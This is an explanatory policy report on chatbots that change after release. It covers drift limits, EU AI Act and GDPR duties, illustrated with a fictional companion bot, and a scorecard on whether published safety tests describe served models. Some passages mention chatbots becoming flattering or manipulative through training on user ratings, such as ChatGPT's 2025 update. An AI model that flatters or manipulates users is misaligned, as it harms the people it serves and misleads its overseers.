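The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests drift limits, under which a model may move only a certain distance from the version that evaluators tested. A model that moves further would be retested automatically, and crossing the limit could also prompt a public notice. Comparing the model with the tested version would catch the slow increase in the example above. Deciding what to measure is hard because a small change to the weights can have a large effect, as when one to three misread reactions ruined three of Kongsilp's models overnight.

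A limit on behaviour is better, but a single overall score would be a poor way to set it. The score of Kongsilp's self-judging model rose from about 13 to 55 and then fell to 27. A rule against scoring below the tested version would have missed the decline, and a rule against any large change would have stopped the model from learning to shop. A sensible limit would keep safety scores close to their tested values, let skills improve, and compare those skills with their best earlier level. It would still depend on the questions asked, and Kaplan's experiments showed that drift can be invisible when reasoning is switched on and obvious when it is off.

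Update logs would record what a model learned from and when. Kongsilp could use them to trace a collapse to particular conversations because there were so few lessons. Cursor used billions of tokens in each cycle, so a list of them would not show which ones taught Composer to issue broken commands. Logs are more useful if the developer also keeps the intermediate versions, so that engineers can find the update after which a fault appeared and restore the version before it.

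Another approach is to put safeguards in a stable part of the model and let only a separate part learn. Kongsilp's results are discouraging for the simple version of this. The original model was frozen in every run, but the adapter still ruined the model's behaviour. Freezing older adapters and adding new ones did not stop the decline either. These designs were meant to protect shopping skills, so they don't directly test whether refusals can be protected this way. The developer can still remove an adapter to get the original model back.

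Checking a model's internal structure might reveal damage before it affects behaviour. If researchers knew which 50 features made a model refuse dangerous requests, they could check those features after every update without trying thousands of prompts. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative acknowledges that current methods mostly describe a fixed model and that nobody has mature tools for following such features through training. The MIT trait scores have the same limitation, because Karny and colleagues calculated their directions for one version of Llama. After retraining, a lower toxicity score might mean that the model had become more respectful or that the old direction no longer measured toxicity.

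The most practical proposal today is to keep what a chatbot learns in bounded, readable text. The forum essay argues that learning is much more dangerous when updates are opaque and can move a model arbitrarily far from the tested version. A filter can check memories stored as text, and the developer can delete them if the chatbot's behaviour drifts too far. Claude's topic files come fairly close to this for an individual user. ChatGPT's summary is less satisfactory because, as OpenAI warns, it is incomplete.

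Readable text can still affect a chatbot's answers in ways a reader would not expect. A reviewer would probably approve the line "Is a nurse; dislikes being lectured" and might never guess that it could lead the chatbot to leave out a warning about an overdose. Anyone who suspected this could check by deleting the line and asking the same question again.

Whether companies will accept this restriction depends partly on how much capability they would give up. According to the forum essay, they are somewhat unlikely to release models with unlimited, opaque learning to the public, especially if readable memory is good enough for most office work. The essay also describes a plausible but uncertain outcome in which companies keep such models mainly for internal use and release tested snapshots, unless open-weight competitors or regulators push them to do otherwise. If opaque learning turns out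 to be much more capable, and open-weight developers offer it first, other companies will be under pressure to follow.

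## 2024 to 2026: European Union rules on AI that changes after sale

Lawmakers wrote the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, with learning systems in mind. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and several articles deal with retraining, logs and monitoring. But those articles apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which excludes most consumer chatbots. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, also postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

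### A chatbot called Wren

Wren is a fictional companion chatbot that a small Portuguese company launched in March 2026. The company licenses the underlying general-purpose model from a large developer. Wren chats by text, remembers its users, and has a human name and face. On the first of each month, the company fine-tunes the model on the previous month's thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and moves all users to the new snapshot.

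Under the Act, the company is Wren's provider, meaning the business that develops an AI system and offers it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work, such as a care home that offers Wren to its residents. Someone who chats with Wren at home is neither, and most of the information that the Act requires goes to deployers and regulators.

### Telling people that they are talking to AI

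Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 50* requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Providers must tell them clearly, no later than when they first use the system. A notice at sign-up therefore seems to be enough, although someone who has confided in Wren every night for six months may need the reminder more than a new user does.

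The company must also mark Wren's text in a way that software can detect. Since Wren was on the market before August, the company had until 2 December 2026 to do this. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, with lower limits for small companies.

Article 50 does not require Wren's company to name the snapshot, announce an update or tell people that their ratings will shape later versions, so the company could make unannounced updates every month and still comply in full.

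Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, also covers every chatbot. It bans systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability. Training on ratings could lead a chatbot toward such behavior without anyone intending it, as it did in Williams and colleagues' experiments. The ban covers unintended effects too, but the Act does not require a provider to look for them if its chatbot is not high-risk.

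### Duties on the model underneath

The developer of the model that Wren uses has its own duties. Since 2 August 2025, Articles 53 and 55 have applied to general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. Developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Omnibus did not change either article.

Article 53 requires the developer to document how it trained and tested the model, and to give this documentation to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, on request. The developer must also give companies such as Wren's a document describing what the model can and cannot do, and must keep both documents up to date. The public gets only a summary of the training content. The Commission's template for this summary includes a field for whether the developer trained the model on users' conversations.

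Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", which is presumed for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These developers must test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Serious incidents include any death or serious harm to someone's health that the system led to, even indirectly.

Developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that signed that chapter give the AI Office a report on the risks of each model with systemic risk. They must update the report if a change undermines their reasons for considering the model safe, and they generally update it at least every six months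 for their most capable models. A developer that retrained such a model monthly could therefore release five versions between updates if none of them seemed to require an earlier one.

The Code always requires attention to four dangers: loss of human control, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A chatbot that becomes a little more flattering each month does not clearly pose any of them.

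Wren's company also changes the model's weights, but this almost certainly doesn't make it a model provider. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that modifying a model makes a company a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing used to train the original model. If the original took 10²⁵ operations and each monthly update takes 10²¹, the company would need more than 270 years of updates to reach it.

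### How Wren could become high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk, in eight areas that include education, employment and law enforcement but not companionship. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, as the provider describes it in instructions, advertising and technical documents. Wren therefore stays outside the high-risk category even if many people treat it as a therapist.

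If the company started selling Wren as a treatment for depression, it would probably have to comply with the rules on medical devices, which could make Wren high-risk. Less obviously, Wren could become high-risk through emotion recognition, which is on the Annex III list. The Act defines this as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as measurements of a person's face or voice. Wren can infer loneliness from typed messages without meeting this definition. If the company added a voice mode designed to detect loneliness from the user's tone, Wren would be high-risk, although its replies might be no more dangerous than before.

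Suppose the company launches this voice mode in January 2028. It must first show, through a conformity assessment, that Wren meets the high-risk requirements. It may be able to do the assessment itself if it follows agreed European standards. Otherwise an outside body must do it.

Wren must then record events automatically. Article 12 requires logs that help to identify risks and substantial modifications and that support later monitoring. Under Article 19, the company must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The Act lists minimum fields only for systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage, so the company would have to decide whether Wren's logs need to include the snapshot, system prompt and memory behind each answer.

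If a high-risk system keeps learning after it goes on sale, the European Commission's *Article 15* requires its provider to prevent "possibly biased outputs" from shaping the system's later inputs, or at least to minimise that risk. Wren's training on ratings is an obvious feedback loop, but it is uncertain whether the flattery it can encourage counts as biased output or whether the phrase refers mainly to discrimination. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal shortcomings in both Article 15 and Article 55.

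Article 72 requires the company to collect and analyse information about Wren's performance for as long as Wren is in use, and to check that it still meets the requirements. The Omnibus dropped a planned compulsory template for this monitoring, and the Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary one by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

### Substantial modification and planned learning

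A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change made after the system goes on sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose it was assessed for. The idea comes from ordinary product safety law, where a rebuilt machine may count as a new one.

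Applied strictly, this could require a new assessment each time a system learned something, so Article 43(4) makes an exception. The European Commission's *Recital 128* explains that a system's learning should not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined the changes in advance and assessed them at the start. For Wren, the company would describe the monthly retraining in the technical documentation and set limits, such as the lowest acceptable score on a test of how Wren responds to suicidal users. It would also have to list the planned changes in its instructions to deployers such as the care home.

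The table applies these rules to a high-risk Wren. Some of the answers are only probable, because the Commission had not yet issued its guidance on substantial modification when CERRE wrote about the subject in June 2026.

| Change to a high-risk Wren | Substantial modification? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly retraining that stays within the limits | No | The company planned and assessed it |
| An update that falls below the limit on the suicide test | Probably | It affects compliance and goes beyond the plan |
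| Replacing the licensed model with a newer one | Depends on the first assessment | The company may or may not have planned for it |
| Weakening the self-harm filter | Probably | It changes a safeguard, even though the weights stay the same |
| Selling Wren as a treatment for depression | Yes | It changes the intended purpose |
| Two years of small declines, each acceptable by itself | Unclear | The definition refers to a single change |

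CERRE, a Brussels research centre, points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad plan saves the company later assessments, but one that is too broad lets it change almost anything. A fixed minimum score on the suicide test would protect users better than a limit on how much worse Wren may get each month, because small declines add up.

CERRE suggests that regulators could catch such gradual decline by requiring a periodic check on whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification. It adds that regulators should weigh this against the extra work for companies. An annual comparison with the originally assessed version would add little work for a company that already tests a new version every month.

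A planned update to one AI system can also cause problems in others that depend on it. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to decide when to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's provider recalibrates it on newer patients, as planned, and its accuracy improves. But the alarm system now receives ratings that its developer never tested it with, and may get worse even though nobody has changed it. Something similar could happen in a chatbot if a company retrained the router without changing the models and filters.

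The exception for planned learning is harder to apply to medical devices, which have their own law on safety assessments. According to Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, it is unclear how the two sets of requirements fit together when a device keeps learning.

The high-risk rules also leave a gap for systems that go on sale before the rules apply. If the company launched its voice mode in November 2027, before that date, it would not have to comply until it significantly changed Wren's design. The Omnibus does not settle whether monthly retraining changes Wren's design or only its numerical parameters. Companies with a nearly finished learning system therefore have a reason to launch it before the deadline.

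### Who receives what

The next table brings the duties together for the text-only Wren of December 2026.

| Duty | Applies from | Does it bind Wren's company? | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say that Wren is AI (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 | Yes | User |
| Mark generated text (Article 50) | 2 December 2026 for products already on sale in August | Yes | Anyone with software that can detect the mark |
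| Explain the use of personal data (data protection law) | May 2018 | Yes | User |
| Document the model (Article 53) | 2 August 2025 | No, only the model's developer | Regulator on request; a separate version for business customers, including Wren's company |
| Summarise the training content (Article 53) | 2 August 2025 | No, only the model's developer | Public |
| Assess risks and report incidents (Article 55) | 2 August 2025 | No, only the developer of a model with systemic risk | Regulator |
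| Keep logs (Articles 12 and 19) | 2 December 2027 | Only if high-risk | Regulator on request |
| Control feedback loops (Article 15) | 2 December 2027 | Only if high-risk | Regulator, through the technical documentation |
| Set out planned changes (Article 43(4)) | 2 December 2027 | Only if high-risk | Regulator and business customers |
| Monitor after sale (Article 72) | 2 December 2027 | Only if high-risk | Regulator |

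Articles 43 and 72 have no practical effect on Wren for now, although the Omnibus did not formally postpone them. They concern high-risk systems, and the rules that put a system in that category do not apply until December 2027.

Regulators have gained stronger inspection powers. The Omnibus generally puts the AI Office in charge when one company makes both the model and the chatbot, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The office can order the company to provide access to the system, explain how it works and keep data. It can also inspect the company's premises in the EU and appoint outside experts. It can use these powers on its own initiative or after a complaint, even before it opens a formal investigation. A national authority is responsible for Wren, whose model comes from another company.

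These powers could let the AI Office inspect chatbots far more closely than any outside researcher has been able to. However, the Office can use them only to enforce the Act. If an ordinary chatbot became more flattering after an update, the Office could ask why only if the change related to a rule that binds the company, such as the ban on harmful manipulation.

### What data protection law adds

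The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to Wren whether or not it is high-risk. A user can ask for a copy of the personal data that the company holds about them, and the company normally has a month to respond. The woman who received dangerous advice about painkillers could use this right to get Monday's conversation and any stored memory about her. She could also argue that the record of her A/B test group is personal data because it is linked to her account. She would have a weaker claim to the system prompt, which is the same for everyone.

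She can also ask the company to correct or erase her data, which works well for conversations and memories but badly for the model's weights. European data protection authorities concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that a regulator could in some cases order a company to delete a model it had trained unlawfully. But when an individual asks for erasure, the company will usually delete the conversation and keep using the snapshot trained on it.

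A user's right to stop future training on her data depends on the company's legal basis under the GDPR for using that data. If the basis is consent, she can withdraw it. If it is the company's "legitimate interests", she can object, and the company must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

Italy's action against the companion chatbot Replika shows that this law is strong but works slowly. In February 2023, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika to suspend its service in the country because of risks to children. In a decision of 10 April 2025, it fined Replika's developer, the American company Luka, €5 million. It found that Luka had no legal basis for processing users' data and no system for checking their ages, according to Insurance Journal's *Italy's Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika's Developer $5.6 Million* (2025). The finding on legal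 basis also covered the development of Replika's language model, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority fined Replika chatbot provider Luka EUR 5 million*.

The Garante opened a separate investigation into how Luka had trained the model. *AI*, the Garante's press release on the fine, also mentioned that a court challenge to the decision was pending. The first order came within days and kept Replika from Italian users, which few other regulators had managed with a chatbot by then. The decision on legal basis took another 26 months, long enough for a company like Wren's to release 26 versions.

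The case was about whether Luka could use people's conversations and whether it protected children. It did not establish whether training on those conversations had made Replika better or worse for its users, and a company with a valid legal basis could still train a chatbot to flatter people.

### Whether the Act puts its duties in the right place

The Act's design has considerable advantages. Most people use chatbots for harmless tasks, and companies update them to fix faults as well as to add features. If each update required a new assessment, a company might have to leave a bad version running during the assessment. OpenAI was able to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update within days. CERRE argues that guidance on substantial modification should not discourage companies from improving their systems, and that routine changes should normally not count as substantial. Companies including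 Apple and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series in which CERRE published this argument, but it is sound. Because the Act regulates the model separately, thousands of small companies also do not have to repeat its developer's tests.

The main criticism is that the duties most relevant to learning systems do not cover most chatbots that learn from the public. Articles 12, 15, 43(4) and 72 would not have applied to ChatGPT in April 2025, even if all of them had been in force, but they would apply to software that ranks job applicants, which a company might retrain once a year. The Act sorts systems by intended purpose, but companion chatbots can do harm through a relationship that develops over months, whatever purpose the provider advertised.

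The rules on A/B tests have the same gap. The Act has a procedure for testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions before launch, which includes a registered plan and the participants' informed consent. CERRE finds no equivalent for other systems. Under the AI Act, Wren's company could test a more affectionate version on half its users without telling them, though it would still need a legal basis for using their data.

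Moving all chatbots into the high-risk category would be a clumsy remedy. As CERRE points out, a general-purpose chatbot has no initial assessment that fixes its purpose, so there is no approved version to compare an update with. But logs and monitoring don't require such an assessment and don't delay fixes, so lawmakers could extend those two duties to any chatbot with many users and leave the assessments for high-risk systems. This would address the strongest part of the criticism with little added burden.

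China's interim measures on human-like interactive services, which five government agencies issued in April 2026, apply to products such as Wren. Duball, in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, reports that the measures took effect on 15 July, limit how the models behave and make providers liable for breaches. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the European model. It covers high-impact uses, the safety of very capable models and transparency for generative AI, according to Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Its maximum fine is only 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and Park (2026) reports that the government is deferring fines for a one-year grace period. Of the EU, China and South Korea, only China has written rules specifically for companion chatbots, but its regulators are also the least likely to let independent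 researchers check whether companies follow them.

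## 2026: Whether published safety tests describe the chatbot being served

Regulators and customers who rely on a developer's safety tests need to know that the results describe the system people are using. This requires a chain of custody, a checkable link between the model the developer tested and the model it serves. In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published a scorecard of how far AI companies let outsiders check that link. They found plenty of safety testing, but no company had a complete chain of custody.

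### Twenty-nine questions

The scorecard covers nine developers that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. It also covers seven hosts, which run models on their servers for customers, often models that other companies developed: Amazon Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate.

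The 29 questions for developers cover version names, changelogs, differences between the chat app and the API, the retirement of old models, safety tests, reproducibility and monitoring by outsiders. Most answers earn 0 or 1 point and a few can earn more, for a maximum of 37. Cohere and AI21 have no comparable chatbot, so two questions don't apply to them and their maximum is 35. Four separate questions apply to the hosts.

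One person scored all nine developers on every question, using public documents, terms of service and ordinary API calls. The researchers fixed the scoring rules beforehand and linked each score to a source and a quoted passage. If every developer scored zero on a question, the researchers searched again for a counterexample. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores but did not score the developers independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would have agreed.

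The developers averaged 16.4 points, or 44.4 per cent of the maximum. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8. Meta's score is less certain than the others, because the company restricted access to its API during part of the study. The answers to particular questions are more informative than the totals, because a machine-readable changelog earns as many points as naming the tested snapshot.

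| What the developer does | Number of developers |
|---|---|
| Puts a version or date in the model names in its API | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes quantitative safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Compares the safety of successive versions | 6 of 9 |
| Documents names that always refer to the same snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Lists which snapshot each alias stands for | 2 of 9 |
| Points out safety-relevant changes in its changelog | 2 of 9 |
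| Names the tested snapshot in its safety report | 1 of 9, and only partially |
| Lets an outsider confirm that the served system is the tested one | 0 of 9 |
| Ties its content policy to a particular version | 0 of 9 |
| Discloses the snapshot behind its chatbot | 0 of 7 |

Anthropic has partly succeeded in publishing safety tests that describe the model it serves. Since Claude 4.6, each full model name has referred to one fixed snapshot, and Anthropic states in the Claude Opus 4.7 system card that it tested the final released snapshot. However, some of the results for dangerous abilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but those scores do not describe the model that customers use.

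All nine companies score zero on whether outsiders can confirm what a company serves, but for different reasons. Outsiders cannot match the other eight developers' results to an exact snapshot, even if they trust the company. They can match most of Anthropic's results to a snapshot by name, but have to trust that the API is running that snapshot with the same prompt and filters. Giving them all the same score on this question makes the companies look more alike than they are.

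### GPT-5, link by link

OpenAI's roughly 40-page system card for GPT-5 gives safety scores by category for several variants of the model. An auditor who wants to know whether those scores apply to a particular ChatGPT answer would have to establish five links.

1. From the score to the tested snapshot. OpenAI reports the scores under names such as gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. These are labels for families of models, and the snapshots behind them can change.
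2. From the tested snapshot to the API. Programmers can request a dated snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI does not state in the card whether this is the one it tested.
3. From the name to the running system. The API returns a model name with each answer, but the auditor cannot check that the weights, system prompt and filters behind the name match those in the test.
4. From the system to its rules. OpenAI's usage policies cover its whole service, so the auditor cannot tell which revision applied to the tested version.
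5. From the API to the app. The auditor cannot tell which snapshot ChatGPT was using or where GPT-5's router sent the question.

OpenAI could repair the first two links by naming the dated snapshot in the card. The date in that name matches GPT-5's release, so most people would reasonably guess that the snapshot is the tested version or something very close. The third link is much harder to repair, because even a clear name is only the company's statement about what it is running.

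The auditor could also rerun the safety tests and compare the scores, though Abraham and Bucknall point out that OpenAI's terms might discourage this. Matching scores would show only that the two systems behave similarly on those questions.

### One name, ten models

The scorecard's clearest example of an alias is deepseek-chat, which went through ten documented releases in 19 months. The dates and descriptions below come from DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026).

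| Date | Version behind deepseek-chat | Main change reported in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 | Better at following instructions |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 | Better reasoning and role-play |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 | Merged with DeepSeek's programming model |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 | Better at mathematics, programming and writing |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | New model, described on a separate page |
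| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | Better reasoning and Chinese writing |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | Thinking and non-thinking modes in one model |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | Less mixing of Chinese and English |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | Described on a separate page |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | Described on a separate page |

DeepSeek disclosed each of these updates with a name and a date, but software that used the alias received a new model each time, even if its programmers never read the log. A three-week evaluation of deepseek-chat that began on 15 September 2025 would have covered three different models. DeepSeek reported no change in refusals and no new safety test in any of the ten entries, although some link to longer documents. It later pointed the alias at V4-Flash and announced that it would retire the name on 24 July 2026.

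Other companies openly use aliases too. Google's automatically updated names always point to the latest stable Gemini model, and Groq redirects requests for some older Llama models to newer ones. Customers get improvements without rewriting their software and aren't cut off when an old model is withdrawn. Those who need stability can request a fixed snapshot, if the developer offers one.

Even a request that names a specific model may go to a different one. On 10 September 2026, DeepSeek retired V4 Flash and temporarily redirected requests for deepseek-v4-flash to V4.1 Flash, which has a new architecture.

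DeepSeek has since disclosed more about its chatbot. On 17 October it announced that its website, app and API alias deepseek-flash had moved to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017. This is very close to the disclosure that all seven companies in the scorecard lacked, but it covers only one day, and outsiders cannot verify it. In November DeepSeek made the app's web search, file reading and safety checks available through the API. Testers should now be able to imitate the app more closely, though the log does not include the app's system prompt.

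Changelogs are also less useful if outsiders learn about a model elsewhere first. On 12 August, Willison's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* (2026) linked to another company's listing because he could find no obvious announcement from DeepSeek. DeepSeek's own changelog entry is dated the next day. A one-day delay could confuse a researcher comparing daily results, though it hardly matters to most customers.

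### The same model on other servers

A published safety test may also not describe the chatbot being served, because a model with the same name can behave differently on another company's servers. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not. Together AI discloses that it serves the open model gpt-oss-120b in a compressed format called MXFP4, while Groq does not disclose the precision it uses for the same weights.

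Developers and cloud providers also retire the same model at different times. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Amazon kept one Cohere model for about 11 months after Cohere retired it. The delay gives customers more time to switch, but they may be using a model its developer no longer supports.

Six of the seven hosts scored three out of four, and Fireworks AI scored two. These scores are little help in judging which host is easiest to inspect. Only Together AI disclosed the quantisation of individual models, and Abraham and Bucknall considered Replicate's method of identifying versions the strongest in the sample.

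### What a content hash can prove

Replicate identifies versions by content hash. A hash function turns any file, however large, into a short string of fixed length. The same file always produces the same string, and changing even one bit produces a completely different one. The identifier in a code example in Docs.rs' *Module replicate_rust::version* has 64 characters, each with 16 possible values, which allows

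16⁶⁴ = 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 10⁷⁷

different strings. Two different files are therefore extremely unlikely to share a hash by accident.

According to Replicate's *Model versions*, a model's author publishes a new version after retraining the model, fixing its code or updating software it depends on. Customers can still request the old version by its hash. This shows that a company can give each version a permanent identifier and keep it available while continuing to improve the model. Companies that don't provide such identifiers are therefore mostly choosing not to, although keeping every old version of a very large model running would be expensive.

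Replicate, the scorecard's best example, does not require a hash for every model. Replicate's *Official models* describes a collection of more than 100 models that the company keeps up to date and customers can call without specifying a version, so their names work like aliases.

Abraham and Bucknall write that an evaluator who records a hash can later verify that the served model is bit-for-bit identical to the tested one. This is true if the evaluator can get the files and calculate the hash. Otherwise, the evaluator has to trust Replicate to run the version it names.

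A hash would still help show whether a closed chatbot is running the weights that were tested. OpenAI could publish the hash of the tested weights in a system card and return the hash of the current weights with each answer. Neither hash would reveal the weights. OpenAI could return the wrong hash, but an inspector with access to its servers could detect that far more easily than they could check a vague statement about "GPT-5". A complete record would also need identifiers for the system prompt, filters and router.

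### A broader index of transparency

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their main models. Of its 100 yes-or-no indicators, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. Seven companies reported on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six with help from an AI agent that searched for public information.

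Two researchers independently scored every indicator and agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 decisions. They settled the other 138 by discussion, then let the companies respond, which raised the average score by nearly 10 points. This method is more reliable than the scorecard's, which used a single rater. However, companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those that did not, so the index partly measures willingness to complete a long questionnaire.

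The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The drop probably overstates the decline in transparency, because the researchers had made many questions stricter and left only nine indicators unchanged. A simpler sign of declining cooperation is that the share of companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74 to 30 per cent, according to the project's official page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

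Companies generally scored low on what happens after a model goes into use. They averaged 43 per cent on monitoring after deployment, which includes reporting misuse, summarising user feedback and stating how they treat good-faith testers. They averaged 29 per cent on the model's impact and 25 per cent on usage data. They did better on release practices, at 69 per cent. All 13 had a changelog, but six disclosed no protocol for naming and retiring versions.

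The next table compares the two studies for the nine developers in the scorecard.

| Developer | Scorecard on updates, 2026 | Transparency index, 2025 | Index indicators on monitoring after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 63% | Declined to take part | – |
| OpenAI | 62% | 35 | 71% |
| Anthropic | 54% | 46 | 57% |
| Google | 49% | 41 | 43% |
| xAI | 41% | 14 | 0% |
| Mistral | 41% | 18 | 43% |
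| DeepSeek | 41% | 32 | 0% |
| AI21 | 34% | 66 | 71% |
| Meta | 22% | 31 | 29% |

AI21 had the third-highest score of the 13 companies in the index but came second to last in the scorecard. Cohere, which declined to take part in the index, had the scorecard's highest percentage. Some of this difference may be because the companies changed their practices between the two studies, but the questions are also very different. AI21 earned many of its points in the index by describing how it acquired its training data, which does not help a customer find out whether last month's model is still running.

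### Permission to test

If companies do not provide a chain of custody, outsiders can test the chatbots themselves, but Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of six of the nine developers may restrict this. Cohere's terms are the most explicit, forbidding use of its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products, which they could plausibly apply to benchmarking. Among the hosts, Together AI also prohibits competitive benchmarking, although it discloses more about quantisation than the other hosts.

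The scorecard counts an explicit ban and a vague clause the same, which is too harsh on companies with vague clauses. As an example of enforcement, it cites Anthropic cutting off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025, reportedly in part over benchmarking. But OpenAI is a direct competitor, and the scorecard includes no case of a company using such a clause against an academic. Researchers have openly published tests of many commercial models. Still, a vague clause may deter a cautious university lawyer even if no company ever enforces it.

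Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for good-faith testing done for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the company within a fixed period. The basic idea is good, but a ban on commercial purposes could exclude professional auditors, who are paid for their work. It would also be better to require notice after testing, because a company notified beforehand could recognise the testers' accounts and treat them differently.

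### Three triggers for disclosure

The same paper proposes three kinds of trigger for when a company should have to disclose a change or test its system again. These would replace general terms in European law, such as "substantial modification", which lack clear behavioural thresholds for most updates.

| Trigger | What would set it off | What the company would have to do | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
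| Capability | A large change in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full safety evaluation | A new version can help with a cyberattack that the old one could not |
| Drift | A measurable change in answers to a large, fixed set of prompts | Update the documentation | ChatGPT becomes more flattering, as in April 2025 |
| Component | A change to the prompt, filters, retrieval, router, tools, computing allowance or tokeniser, which splits text into pieces | Record the change publicly by a deadline | OpenAI shortens thinking times, as in January 2026 |

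The component trigger is the most practical of the three. A company knows when it has edited a prompt, so nobody has to agree on how much behaviour must change before the rule applies. With a seven-day deadline, people who noticed worse answers after OpenAI shortened thinking times would have had a likely explanation by mid-January instead of February.

The drift trigger would catch changes that do not involve a listed component, such as ordinary retraining. It could have caught ChatGPT's flattery only if the prompts tested for flattery. OpenAI's own launch tests did not check for it.

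### Thresholds, secrets and costs

Companies can train a model to do well on the prompts that regulators use while its behaviour changes elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge this risk and suggest changing the tests regularly or letting trusted outsiders use secret ones. Either would help, but changing the questions would make the drift trigger harder to run, because a company could not compare January's answers with June's. Using some permanent questions and some secret ones would be a reasonable compromise.

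Random variation would also set off false alarms. Suppose a drift test has 20 independent measures, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64 per cent. Reducing each measure's false-alarm rate to 0.25 per cent brings the total down to about 5 per cent, at the usual cost of missing some small changes. The paper leaves the actual thresholds open, and regulators would have to settle them before anyone could judge how well the system works.

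Companies also worry about security and trade secrets. Google argued in its answers to Wan and colleagues that competitors or attackers could combine details such as the amount of training computation and the model's architecture to work out how Google builds its models. This is a fair reason to keep some technical details private, but a poor one for withholding a snapshot's name or the date a filter changed. Publishing exactly what a safety filter blocks could help attackers, but a version number and a short description would usually be enough for someone investigating a strange answer.

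The work involved depends on which changes require a log entry. Companies that manage their software competently already record changes to prompts and filters, so publishing a basic log should take little extra work. A company that released a version every five hours, as Cursor has done, would make about 1,750 entries a year. Few people would read them all, but monitoring software could if the log were machine-readable. Only two of the nine developers had a machine-readable changelog.

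Repeating a full safety evaluation is expensive and could delay a useful fix. Abraham and Bucknall point out that aviation, medicine and medical devices already have rules for reporting and re-evaluating changes. These industries show that such rules can coexist with new technology, but their products seldom change several times a week. A sensible rule would let companies release urgent safety fixes immediately and finish the evaluation afterwards.

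A more basic limitation is that the scorecard uses only public evidence. Any of these companies might have excellent internal records linking each test to the exact system it serves. Abraham and Bucknall caution that a low score is not evidence of misconduct. A high score also does not show that a company makes fewer undisclosed changes. Chauvin and colleagues' monitoring detected no changes on OpenAI's API, so the lack of a public link between tests and the served system does not necessarily mean the model is unstable, at least outside the app.

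## 2025 to 2026: United States rules and lawsuits on consumer chatbots

American states began regulating consumer chatbots in 2025, mainly by requiring companies to tell people they were talking to AI. In September 2026 California went further, requiring companies to reassess a companion chatbot's risks to children whenever they substantially change it, and requiring larger companies to hire outside auditors. The federal government has so far relied mostly on requests for information and voluntary commitments.

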